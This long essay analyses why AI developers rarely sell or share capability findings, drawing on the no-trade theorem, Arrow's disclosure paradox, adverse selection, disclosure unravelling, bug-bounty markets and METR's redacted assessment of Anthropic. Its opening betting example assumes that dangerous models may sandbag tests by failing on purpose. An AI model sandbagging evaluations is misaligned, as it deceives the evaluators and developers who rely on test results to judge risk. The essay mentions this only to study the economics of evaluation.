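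Suppose a model fails a cyber test. The first developer thinks a harmless model would fail 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. The second puts these figures at 60% and 20%. They disagree about both figures, but each thinks a harmless model is three times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, so the result gives them no new reason to bet against each other. Now suppose the second developer instead thinks that dangerous models often sandbag, and so would fail 75% of the time, while harmless ones would fail 90% of the time. If both developers started at even odds, the first now thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous, and the second thinks there is about a 45% chance. At a price of 35 cents, the first would sell and the second would buy a contract that pays a dollar if the model is dangerous.

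The disagreement can persist even when only one side has seen the result. Morris gives an example of overconfidence that also applies to AI developers. Two companies think a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. One has tested it privately and thinks its test is right three times out of four. The other has not tested the model and thinks the first company's test is right only two times out of three. They agree that the first company will predict whether the model has the ability, receiving $24 from the second if it is right and paying the second $60 if it is wrong.

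The first company expects to gain 3/4 × $24 − 1/4 × $60 = $3. The second expects to gain 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $24 = $4 (Morris's slide has 2, which looks like an error). The first company has no reason to misreport its result, since it would expect to lose $39 by predicting the opposite. The second company accepts the bet, even after allowing for its rival's private information, because it thinks the rival overrates the test.

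So if premise 3 fails, we should expect more betting. But bets about sandbagging are hard to settle, because a company that thinks a model hides its ability in tests will not want to rely on another test. The developers could wait for a real attack, but that might take years or never happen.

The effect on sales of findings is less clear, because a buyer that distrusts the seller's tests will offer less for the results than the seller thinks they are worth, while one that trusts the tests more than the seller does will offer more.

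### Who knows what about whom

Developers do not generally know which tests their rivals have run. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that between March and June 2026 it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR calls this access unprecedented, and the four companies are unlikely to have had similar access to one another.

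Premise 4 can still hold despite this ignorance. A description of the state of the world can include which tests each company has run, so a careful company can allow for the possibility that its rival has tested the model. But to reason as Ann and Bob did, the companies would need a shared understanding of how likely each was to have run each test, and it is hard to see where they would get one.

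Exact common knowledge is very demanding, so theorists have asked whether a slightly weaker condition would be enough. One candidate is a large but finite number of layers, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on fifty times. Suppose two companies agree to a bet over an unreliable email system that loses one message in a hundred. Their computers automatically acknowledge every message, including acknowledgements, until one is lost. After fifty messages, the companies have dozens of layers of knowledge. But the company whose last message got no reply thinks it slightly more likely that its own message was lost than that the reply was. However many messages have gone through, that company sees a roughly even chance that the other is one layer behind.

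Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better approximation to common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on without end. Suppose a lawyer announces the deal on a conference call, and each company independently has a 99% chance of hearing her. If both hear, each is 99% sure that the other did too, and the deal is common 99%-belief, which fifty emails could not achieve.

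The distinction matters because, as Morris explains, a large finite number of layers is not enough to rule out trade. With some qualifications, common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 is enough for approximate versions of the no-trade theorem. Monderer and Samet proved a similar result about agreement. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common *p*-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). If *p* is 99%, they differ by at most two percentage points. On a contract that pays $1 million if the event happens, the two sides could then expect to gain at most $20,000 between them, which might be less than their legal fees. For bets, replacing common knowledge with common *p*-belief at *p* close to 1 therefore changes the theorem's prediction very little.

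They can have the opposite effect on deals that would benefit both sides. Morris describes a buyer who values an object at *c* more than its basic value, and a seller who values it at *c* less. They can trade at the basic value and each gain *c*. But there is a small chance that the seller secretly knows that the object is worth *M* less than usual, and an equal chance that the buyer secretly knows that it is worth *M* more. An uninformed buyer who puts the chance of an informed seller at δ compares the possible loss with the possible gain:

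ψ = δ(*M* − *c*) / ((1 − δ)*c*).

If ψ is common knowledge, trade is possible as long as it is no greater than 1.

The object could be the rights to an unreleased AI model that a larger company could put to better use. Suppose *c* is 1 and *M* is 11, in millions of dollars. If there is a 5% chance that the other side has a decisive private test result, ψ is about 0.53 and the companies can trade. At 10%, ψ rises to about 1.11 and they can no longer trade.

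Trade becomes difficult when neither company knows what the other thinks the chance is. At 5%, the buyer is willing to trade only if it is at least 53% sure that an uninformed seller would also be willing. Otherwise it has too much reason to think that it will only meet a seller with bad news. The seller makes the same calculation about the buyer, and each also has to consider what the other believes about its own willingness. A deal can therefore collapse even though both companies privately think the risk is acceptable. Morris calls this confidence in the other side's willingness "market confidence", and suggests that its loss helped to stop trading in asset-backed securities in the autumn of 2008, including some with no obvious losses.

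This is a more promising explanation than the other failed premises for why developers exchange so few findings. AI developers keep their testing secret, and each might reasonably worry about what the other has found. But the explanation requires a deal that would benefit both sides, and the no-trade theorem assumes that no such deal exists. It also applies more directly to transferring a model than to selling a finding, because the buyer of a finding is paying to learn what the seller knows.

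### Risk aversion and rationality

Premise 1 is probably the most likely of the five to hold. It requires only weak risk aversion, so a large company that cares about its average profit and is indifferent to moderate risks satisfies it.

A company in serious trouble may not be risk-averse. Suppose a developer has $50 million and will close unless it can find $100 million. An even bet of $50 million gives it a 50% chance of survival, so it might accept that bet, or one at somewhat worse odds. A developer might also take risks if it thought that only the leader in AI would make much money, because a risky plan that might put it in first place could be better than a steady second. Limited liability can also make risk attractive, since a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it does. In each case, the lack of risk aversion makes bets more likely.

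The theorem also assumes that traders reason correctly and count on others to do the same. Developers employ people who can reason this way, but those people may not be the ones who decide on a deal. They may also trust their own company's tests too much, as in Morris's example. Mistakes could stop a good deal as well as cause a bad one, but dropping this assumption usually leads to more speculation, because someone who fails to ask why the other side wants to bet will accept bets that a more careful person would refuse.

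### What a failed premise can explain

The no-trade theorem's assumptions are sufficient for there to be no trade, but they are not necessary. If one of them fails, the theorem no longer predicts anything, and trade may or may not occur. Showing that an assumption is unrealistic for AI developers therefore doesn't explain why they exchange so few findings. It rules out the theorem as the explanation, and another is still needed.

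Most failures of the theorem's assumptions give developers reasons to insure, buy or bet, which makes the lack of trade more puzzling. If the assumptions are badly wrong, we should expect more deals than the theorem allows, and we need another explanation for why so few appear to happen.

The absence of bets between developers does not show that the theorem's assumptions hold. Morris describes a 2000 result by Yossi Feinberg about people who never had a stage at which they all had the same information. Roughly, such people share a common prior if and only if they could never have common knowledge of a bet they all wanted to make. If developers are in this position, saying that they do not bet because they share a prior comes close to repeating that they do not bet.

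A motive to trade does not guarantee a deal. Morris mentions a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain which of them values it more, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises them. For example, a developer might hold out for a high price for its finding and lose a buyer who would have paid a lower but still acceptable price. This could limit exchange even among perfectly rational companies, but it explains why people fail to make deals that would benefit them both, whereas Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is about people who can gain only at each other's expense.

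The theorem's central insight does not need all five premises. Someone's willingness to make a deal is evidence about what they know, and it is rational to take that into account even if markets are incomplete and people have different priors. Morris suggests that economists should keep this insight when they relax the assumption of common priors. It applies to a wide range of deals. For example, an insurer should ask why a developer wants cover just before a release, and a company offered the rights to an unreleased model should ask what the owner has found in its tests.

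How worrying an offer is depends on what motives the other side could have. If two companies have no risks to insure and read the evidence the same way, one would offer a bet only because it expects to win at the other's expense. A company that offers to sell a finding has a more innocent motive because it wants the money. Its offer does suggest that it expects to lose less than the price by informing a rival. That might be because the finding is trivial, or because it helps with choosing safeguards but reveals little about how to build a stronger model. In the second case, the finding is just as useful to the buyer even though the seller is eager to sell it.

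## Why a buyer cannot easily judge a finding before paying

A company selling a finding has to persuade the buyer that it is worth the price, which is hard to do without revealing the finding. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Deals fail here for a different reason than in the no-trade theorem, but the two are easy to confuse because in both cases one side knows more than the other.

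### Arrow's disclosure problem

A developer can't try out a rival's test report and return it, as a buyer might with a used car, because it keeps what it learned from reading. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a paradox: a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost."

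The problem would go away if sellers could control how buyers use information, but Arrow doubted that any law could fully give them that control. In his example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Anyone who then uses the metal for its heat resistance is using the discovery, and so is an inventor who is led by it to test chemically similar metals. Similarly, if a rival learned that a certain training method makes models far better at breaking into networks, it could try the method or a close variation, and the original developer would struggle to prove where the idea came from.

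An offer to sell a finding can reveal part of what the finding says. In the earlier examples, safeguards cost a developer 10 and an unguarded dangerous model costs it 100. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a training method it plans to use will make its model dangerous. It would pay up to 9 for a finding that settled the question. A rival then offers to sell it a finding about that method, without disclosing the result. If companies that discover a danger offer to sell the result 60% of the time, and companies that find nothing do so 5% of the time, the offer alone raises the developer's estimate from 10% to about 57%. The developer now has good reason to build the safeguards without buying the report. The most it would pay for the report has fallen from 9 to about 4.3, so the seller has lost more than half of its possible price by making the offer.

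People who sell software flaws face the same problem. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, drew on his own attempts to sell flaws after five years at the US National Security Agency. He warned that even a vague description may reveal too much, because a skilled buyer who knows roughly where to look can find the flaw without paying.

Even a seller that finds one buyer may not find a second. Arrow pointed out that any buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. If a developer sold a finding to one rival, that rival might soon pass it on to the others.

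Arrow's problem would disappear if a buyer could read a report and reliably forget it after turning it down. His buyer and seller have something to gain from a deal, but they can't find a safe way to agree on a price. Forgetting the report would not help two companies in the position that the no-trade theorem describes, because they have nothing to gain from a deal.

### Adverse selection

Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information might pay what similar information was worth on average in the past. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how badly paying the average can fail, using the example of used cars, whose owners know which ones are bad.

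Suppose a finding's quality, *v*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller loses *v* by revealing the finding, perhaps because it helps a competitor, and the finding is worth 1.5*v* to the buyer. If the quality is 0.8, the seller loses 0.8 and the finding is worth 1.2 to the buyer, so a price of 1 would benefit both. If both sides could see the quality, they would trade every finding and together gain an average of 0.25 per finding.

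Now suppose only the seller knows *v*. At a price *p* of up to 1, sellers offer only the findings that cost them *p* or less to reveal. The average quality of these is *p*/2, so they are worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price on average. At a price above 1, sellers offer every finding, but the findings are worth only 0.75 to the buyer on average. The buyer therefore loses money on average at any price, so no findings are sold, even though every sale would have created value.

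A buyer might find this out gradually. It first offers 0.75, the average value of a finding to it. Sellers who value their findings at more than 0.75 drop out. The remaining findings are worth about 0.56 to the buyer on average, so it lowers its offer to that, and more sellers drop out. By the tenth offer, the price is below 0.06.

Whether this collapse happens depends on how much the findings are worth to the buyer and how much the seller loses by revealing them, particularly on whether the findings worth most to the buyer are also the ones the seller loses most by revealing.

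| Cost to the seller | Value to the buyer | Range of *v* | What they can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 1.5*v* | 0 to 1 | Nothing |
| *v* | 1.5*v* | 0.2 to 1 | The worse half, at a price of 0.6 |
| *v* | 2.5*v* | 0 to 1 | Everything, at a price between 1 and 1.25 |
| 0.3 for every finding | 1.5*v* | 0 to 1 | Everything, at a price between 0.3 and 0.75 |

In the last case, the buyer will get some worthless findings, but sellers have no special reason to hold back the good ones. A finding that helps a developer choose safeguards, and reveals little about how to build a stronger model, is closer to this case. A finding about a powerful training method is closer to the first case, because the same facts that make it valuable to a rival would hurt the seller if revealed. We should therefore expect adverse selection to damage trade more in findings about training methods than in findings about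 safeguards.

A buyer in Akerlof's market, like a trader in Milgrom and Stokey's, wonders why the other person wants to sell. Akerlof's traders give up real gains when they refuse to trade, whereas Milgrom and Stokey's lose nothing because they start from an efficient allocation.

Arrow's disclosure problem can also cause Akerlof's adverse selection problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a seller who hides the information because a buyer who inspected it could not unlearn it. Buyers then pay the average price, so sellers of the most valuable information leave the market.

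### Why good results should come out, and why some do not

A diamond seller can avoid the average price by letting the customer weigh the stone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a customer can also learn from what a seller leaves out. Suppose a box could hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows the number, and the law forbids lying. If the seller labels the box "at least six", a careful customer will assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller leaves the box unlabeled, the customer will assume it is empty.

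Economists call the resulting process unravelling. Suppose a developer's safety test is equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a safer model. Customers know that each developer has a score and can check any score it publishes. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 50, so every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the remaining developers averaged 25, so those with scores between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish.

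In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the customer can detect any withholding. The customer's best strategy is then extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

Milgrom and a co-author proved the no-trade theorem a year later, and both results depend largely on rational suspicion. In the no-trade theorem, suspicion stops people from betting, whereas in unravelling it makes them reveal what they know without being paid. If unravelling worked perfectly among AI developers, they would have hardly any capability findings left to sell.

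A seller usually cannot prove that a capability finding is true without revealing most of what the buyer wanted. This is Arrow's problem, and it is why unravelling does not make findings saleable. Diamond sellers avoid the problem because a customer can weigh a diamond without acquiring it.

It can also stall when a developer publishes results for free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. His explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

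Suppose customers think there is a probability *q* that a developer ran the safety test. To keep the formula short, let scores run from 0 to 1. A developer that ran the test withholds any score below some cutoff *t*, and at the cutoff it must be indifferent between publishing and letting customers assume the average for silent developers:

*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

The first term in the numerator represents developers that never ran the test, whose models are average, and the second represents developers hiding a bad score. The solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

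| Probability, in customers' view, that the developer ran the test | Share of results it withholds |
|---|---|
| 50% | The worst 41% |
| 75% | The worst 33% |
| 96% | The worst 17% |
| 99% | The worst 9% |
| 100% | None |

Even a small doubt about whether a test took place makes it much easier for developers to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a related case, in which a seller's test usually reveals the truth but is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then make an ambiguous statement to pass as one whose test was inconclusive. This is a realistic worry for capability evaluations, where a low score may only reflect poor testing.

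The reasoning gives mixed predictions about what developers publish when they release a model. Their safety frameworks name the main dangers they test for, so readers of a system card will notice if it has nothing on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not if it omits an experimental test that nobody outside the company had heard of. Silence is also hard to interpret when the system card is late. OpenAI released GPT-4o about three months before its card, and during that time customers could not tell whether a missing result was bad, unfinished or awaiting publication.

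Grossman also assumes that all customers rank products the same way. A result showing that a model can break into well-defended networks is bad news for a regulator and perhaps good news for a security firm that wants to buy access. When audiences disagree about which result is worst, no single inference from the developer's silence suits them all. A developer may also withhold a result because publishing it would help a competitor, a reason that Dye deliberately set aside.

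### Remedies and their limits

Akerlof thought brand names partly solve the problem he described, because a disappointed customer can stop buying. The leading AI developers are few and expect to deal with each other for years, which should help. But a buyer can punish a seller only if it finds out that the seller misled it. A developer that builds safeguards because of a false warning may never learn that its model was harmless. Reputation also works best when people trade often, and Miller doubted that researchers sold enough flaws to build a useful record.

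A trusted third party, perhaps an evaluator like METR, which has seen non-public evidence at four developers, could check the finding and tell the buyer whether the evidence supports it. Miller considered such intermediaries crucial. Their main limitation is that they can confirm a result's accuracy more easily than they can judge its value, which depends on beliefs and plans that the buyer would have to reveal to them. Scarce intermediaries can also charge a lot. *Conditional Recall* predicts that lawyers and the legal system would take much of the value of the trade if they were the only source of credibility.

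*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes replacing the intermediary with AI agents. The buyer and seller each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to stop outsiders from seeing what happens inside it. The agents inspect the information and bargain over it. According to the summary in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), if the agents agree, the system releases the information and commits the payment in a single transaction, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

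If the hardware is secure, this comes close to a buyer that can read a report and forget it. The agents may misjudge the price, but the proposal's budget caps and acceptance thresholds keep most of the gains across a wide range of errors. An agent reading a report of a capability finding can also check its statistics but not whether the seller ran the tests properly, for which it might need to test the model itself. Even if the negotiation fails, the buyer learns that a finding exists.

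The buyer could instead pay later, once it knows what it got. Miller once agreed to sell a flaw to a US government agency for $80,000 if it worked on a particular system. He handed it over for evaluation, and more than two weeks later the agency was still deciding. Increasingly nervous, he settled for $50,000 with no conditions. Deferred payment would be harder still for a capability finding. If the buyer heeds a warning and prevents the harm, nothing happens that could trigger the payment, and the buyer can say it would have built the safeguards anyway.

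*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) answers Arrow with the case of an inventor who has little money, no legal protection and an idea that is easy to copy. The inventor can negotiate a contingent contract before revealing the idea, or reveal it first and negotiate afterwards. Even if he reveals it first, he can expect a sizable share of its value, because he can threaten to tell the buyer's competitor.

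For example, suppose an invention would earn a company 10 if only that company had it, and would earn two competitors 3 each if both had it. Once the inventor has shown the invention to the first company, that company would lose 7 if the second learned of it. The second would pay at most 3 to learn of it. The first company therefore has good reason to pay the inventor between 3 and 7 to stay quiet, and it can make the payment depend on still having no competitor, so that the inventor keeps his word.

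This solution works badly for safety information. A finding is just as useful for choosing safeguards when other developers also have it, so a threat to share it with them gives the buyer no reason to pay. The threat would work for a finding about how to build stronger models, but the seller would then probably be one of the buyer's competitors. If the finding would also help criminals, threatening to spread it begins to look like blackmail. The later paper *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) is less encouraging about the most valuable ideas. In its model, inventors protect large inventions mainly through secrecy when legal protection is limited and disclosure makes imitation easier.

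Reciprocal testing avoids much of the difficulty. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither had to judge an unseen report, because each produced its own evidence. Companies can also agree to such an exchange before either knows the results, which prevents them from offering only their least valuable findings. The tester still decides how hard to look and how much to pass on. Access is a bigger limitation. Models on sale are easy to test this way, but a developer that lets a rival test an unreleased model reveals much of what it might have wanted to keep secret.

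### How people sell software vulnerabilities

People regularly buy and sell dangerous information about software. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products so that it can fix them. Brokers and spyware firms buy flaws for use in attacks, usually by governments that want to break into devices.

This market worked poorly when Miller described it in 2007. Published estimates of the value of a flaw in a popular web browser ranged from $5,000 to $250,000. He helped an acquaintance sell another flaw and agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company, but then learned that the software's maker had already fixed it.

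Bounties have since become much more orderly. Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied Google's programme in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type of flaw and severity, and its engineers check each report and decide the exact amount. The researcher has to reveal the flaw before being paid, which Arrow's paradox suggests is risky, but a company that cheated researchers would soon receive fewer reports.

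Wang and colleagues examined 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by about 200%. It then received about 13 more bugs a month (37%), although the statistical tests were inconclusive about whether the higher rewards caused this increase. There was stronger evidence that they increased the number of high-value bugs, as experienced researchers shifted their attention to these and a few very productive newcomers joined. So sellers in this market seem to respond to price, at least for high-value bugs.

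Buyers who want software flaws for use in attacks have found other ways to limit their risk. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses leaked emails to reconstruct how an Italian spyware firm bought previously unknown flaws. For its first purchase, the firm had three days to test that the product worked. The seller charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of court records, leaks and press reports, reports that the firm paid this seller in monthly instalments, with half up front in one case.

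The same compilation shows that advertised prices are unreliable. A Russian broker publicly offered up to $20 million but paid $1.3 million for eight exploits, or about $162,000 each, in a sale that a US court case later exposed. The comparison is rough because the offer was a maximum and the eight exploits may have been less valuable. According to the compilation, brokers historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, and those who arranged sales for others took a commission of around 15% to 17%.

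A software flaw is easier to verify than a capability finding because the buyer can usually get a copy of the software and test the flaw, and one clear demonstration may be enough. A capability finding is a claim about how often a model succeeds under certain conditions, and a buyer without the model can't repeat the test. Flaws are also easier to price because there are many similar ones and the industry has a common scale for their severity. Arrow's average price for a class of information is therefore a reasonable starting point for flaws, but nobody has a record of hundreds of sales of capability findings. The seller in a bounty programme is also typically an independent researcher who loses little by informing the buyer.

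AI has recently increased the work of checking findings. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that low-quality submissions, often written by AI, have flooded bounty platforms. The volume in one platform's queue rose by 334% in three weeks, and the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after such a flood. Platforms have responded by requiring working demonstrations, capping submissions or taking a deposit that the sender loses if the report is spam.

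These rules keep out some good researchers along with the bad reports. In Oyama and colleagues' model, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports cost nothing, this raised the company's total costs by about 9%, because attackers found more flaws first. With a modest checking cost, the increase was under 1%, and when checking cost more than a certain amount, the stricter rules saved the company money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that bounty programmes will increasingly pay for well-validated reports as AI makes suspected flaws cheap to produce. The same could happen with capability findings if AI agents start to run evaluations and write plausible reports in bulk.

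AI developers already buy some information through bounty programmes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but notes significant gaps in what they cover. Anthropic's model safety bounty was open only by invitation. These programmes mostly pay for reports of flaws in the buyer's own systems. The buyer has the model and can check the claim, whereas a developer buying a finding about a rival's unreleased model cannot.

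### What would increase trade

If the difficulty of judging findings keeps developers from trading them, trade should increase once developers use common tests. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could introduce such tests. Trade should also increase if developers sign deals before testing, because the seller then cannot withhold its best results.

Independent checking should matter more for findings about unreleased models, because a buyer can already check findings about released ones itself. An evaluator could hold a deposit from the seller and keep it if the evidence turned out to be fabricated, as some bounty platforms do with spam. A public register of planned tests would make it more noticeable when developers didn't report their results. This would lead them to publish more results for free, which might leave them with fewer to sell.

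Pooling findings for free should be easier than selling them, because members do not have to agree on a price for something they have not seen. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a free pool, but it has published no example of its members sharing a capability finding. Unless members are sharing findings without disclosing it publicly, better ways to judge a finding may not be enough to make developers share one.

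## What a developer loses by informing a competitor

A developer might know exactly what its finding is worth to a rival and still refuse to sell it, because the sale would make the rival a stronger competitor. Even if the two trusted each other completely and agreed about what the evidence means, the developer would not sell if it expected to lose more than the rival would pay.

### When danger and ability are the same thing

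*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Customers would pay for several of them. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or an attacker exploit them. A model that can carry out long plans is useful to almost any business. The list also includes AI development, which a developer may value more than anything it could sell, because a model with that ability can help build its successor.

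A rival that hears about such a result therefore learns how to protect itself, but also that the ability is within reach, which gives it a reason to keep working on an approach it might otherwise have dropped. It may also learn from the evidence how the score rose with computing power or when in training the ability appeared. It can also guess roughly when a strong new product will come out.

Information about risks is hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell both governments and each other about risks, but give commercially sensitive details of how they build models only to governments. It classes evidence of dangerous capabilities as risk information and information about a model's capabilities as commercially sensitive. A report that a new model can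 find unknown software flaws is both. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap and does not propose a precise boundary.

Some findings reveal much less. If a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, a rival learns something about the model's limits but nothing about how to build a better model.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

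METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public evidence that a developer worries about informing its rivals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

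Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic provided measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power it used for each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

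METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely publish the broadest conclusions. Under an approach to transparency it had set out on 14 October, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe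 without revealing what they concealed.

Mowshowitz points out that the missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. A competitor could use it to decide where to spend its own money. The scores of unreleased models were also informative. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but the internal models make a lasting acceleration much harder to deny.

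Nobody outside the two organisations can check whether all the redacted material would have helped a rival, and a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. Some of the published conclusions were unwelcome, which counts against this suspicion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

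Other evidence makes the suspicion more reasonable. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. A competitor would gain little from learning about that uncertainty, so competition is a weak reason for leaving it out.

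A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, again because the material could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked in a reply under the same title for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. This answers Anthropic's stated reason well, since members of Parliament do not train AI models, though the company could still worry about a leak.

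On the day White sent that letter, Anthropic published its loss record, which covers three unreleased models. METR had seen measurements from the same stage of training, although it isn't public whether the loss record was among the evidence Anthropic redacted. OpenAI had released its own record in the meantime. A developer may lose less by revealing something once its main rival has revealed the same thing.

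### Why an evaluator cannot simply sell what it knows

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it has probably seen inside more competing developers than any of them has. But an evaluator that needs a developer's approval to publish non-public information is very unlikely to have the right to sell it to a competitor. Even if its contract didn't forbid the sale, an evaluator that sold findings would probably never get access again.

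Developers seem to guard their information more closely when they give evaluators more of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to give away than the team that spent eleven weeks with its research data.

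METR also had to manage rivalry when it assessed several companies at once. According to its thread about the project, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participants, which could then approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR offered companies a "silent exit option", contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A competitor would probably value those comparisons more than anything else in the report.

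A developer also has to consider that someone might break into the evaluator's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses.

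Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer would accept these risks. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine that information and publish a conclusion. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators with this kind of access publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Competitors can learn more from more detailed reports, so developers and evaluators will probably keep arguing about redactions.

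### When competing firms share information

In the 1980s economists began to study when competing firms would want to share what they know. In the standard models, each firm decides whether to share before it learns anything, and a firm that agrees to share tells the truth. The firms then compete by setting either output or prices.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is *A* minus their total output. *A* is equally likely to be 12 or 24, and only the first firm will find out which before choosing its output. If the first firm keeps this secret, the second produces 6 units in either case. The first produces 3 units when *A* is 12 and 9 when *A* is 24, and its average profit is 45. The second firm's average profit is 36. If the first firm shares what it learns, each firm produces 4 units when *A* is 12 and 8 when *A* is 24, and each makes an average profit of 40.

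Sharing is therefore worth 4 to the second firm and costs the first firm 5, so no payment for the information would leave both better off. The first firm loses because an informed rival produces more when demand is high, which pushes the market price down when there is the most money to make.

The answer can change if the firms compete on price, or if the secret concerns one firm's own costs:

| What only the first firm learns | What firms choose | Its average profit if it keeps the secret | Its average profit if it shares | Better for the first firm |
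|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for both firms | Quantity | 45 | 40 | Secrecy |
| Demand for both firms | Price | 76.5 | 80 | Sharing |
| Its own cost | Quantity | 38.25 | 40 | Sharing |
| Its own cost | Price | 54.5 | 53.9 | Secrecy |

In the two price examples, each firm's sales equal *A* minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. In the two cost examples, the first firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 0 or 6, and the second firm's is 3. *A* is fixed at 21 when firms choose quantities and at 18 when they choose prices.

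When firms compete on price, an informed rival charges more when demand is high, which sends customers to the first firm. When they compete on quantity and costs are uncertain, a rival that knows the first firm has low costs produces less, which leaves more of the market to the first firm.

Xavier Vives proved the two demand results for firms with competing products in 1984. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that firms choosing quantities would conceal what they know about common demand, and in 1986 she proved both results for costs. Michael Raith combined most of this work into one general model in 1996 and traced the results to two effects. First, when firms tell rivals about conditions that affect everyone, their choices move together, which helps firms that compete on price and hurts firms that compete on quantity. Second, a firm that tells rivals about itself lets them adjust, which is usually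 profitable, although firms that compete on price do better to hide their costs.

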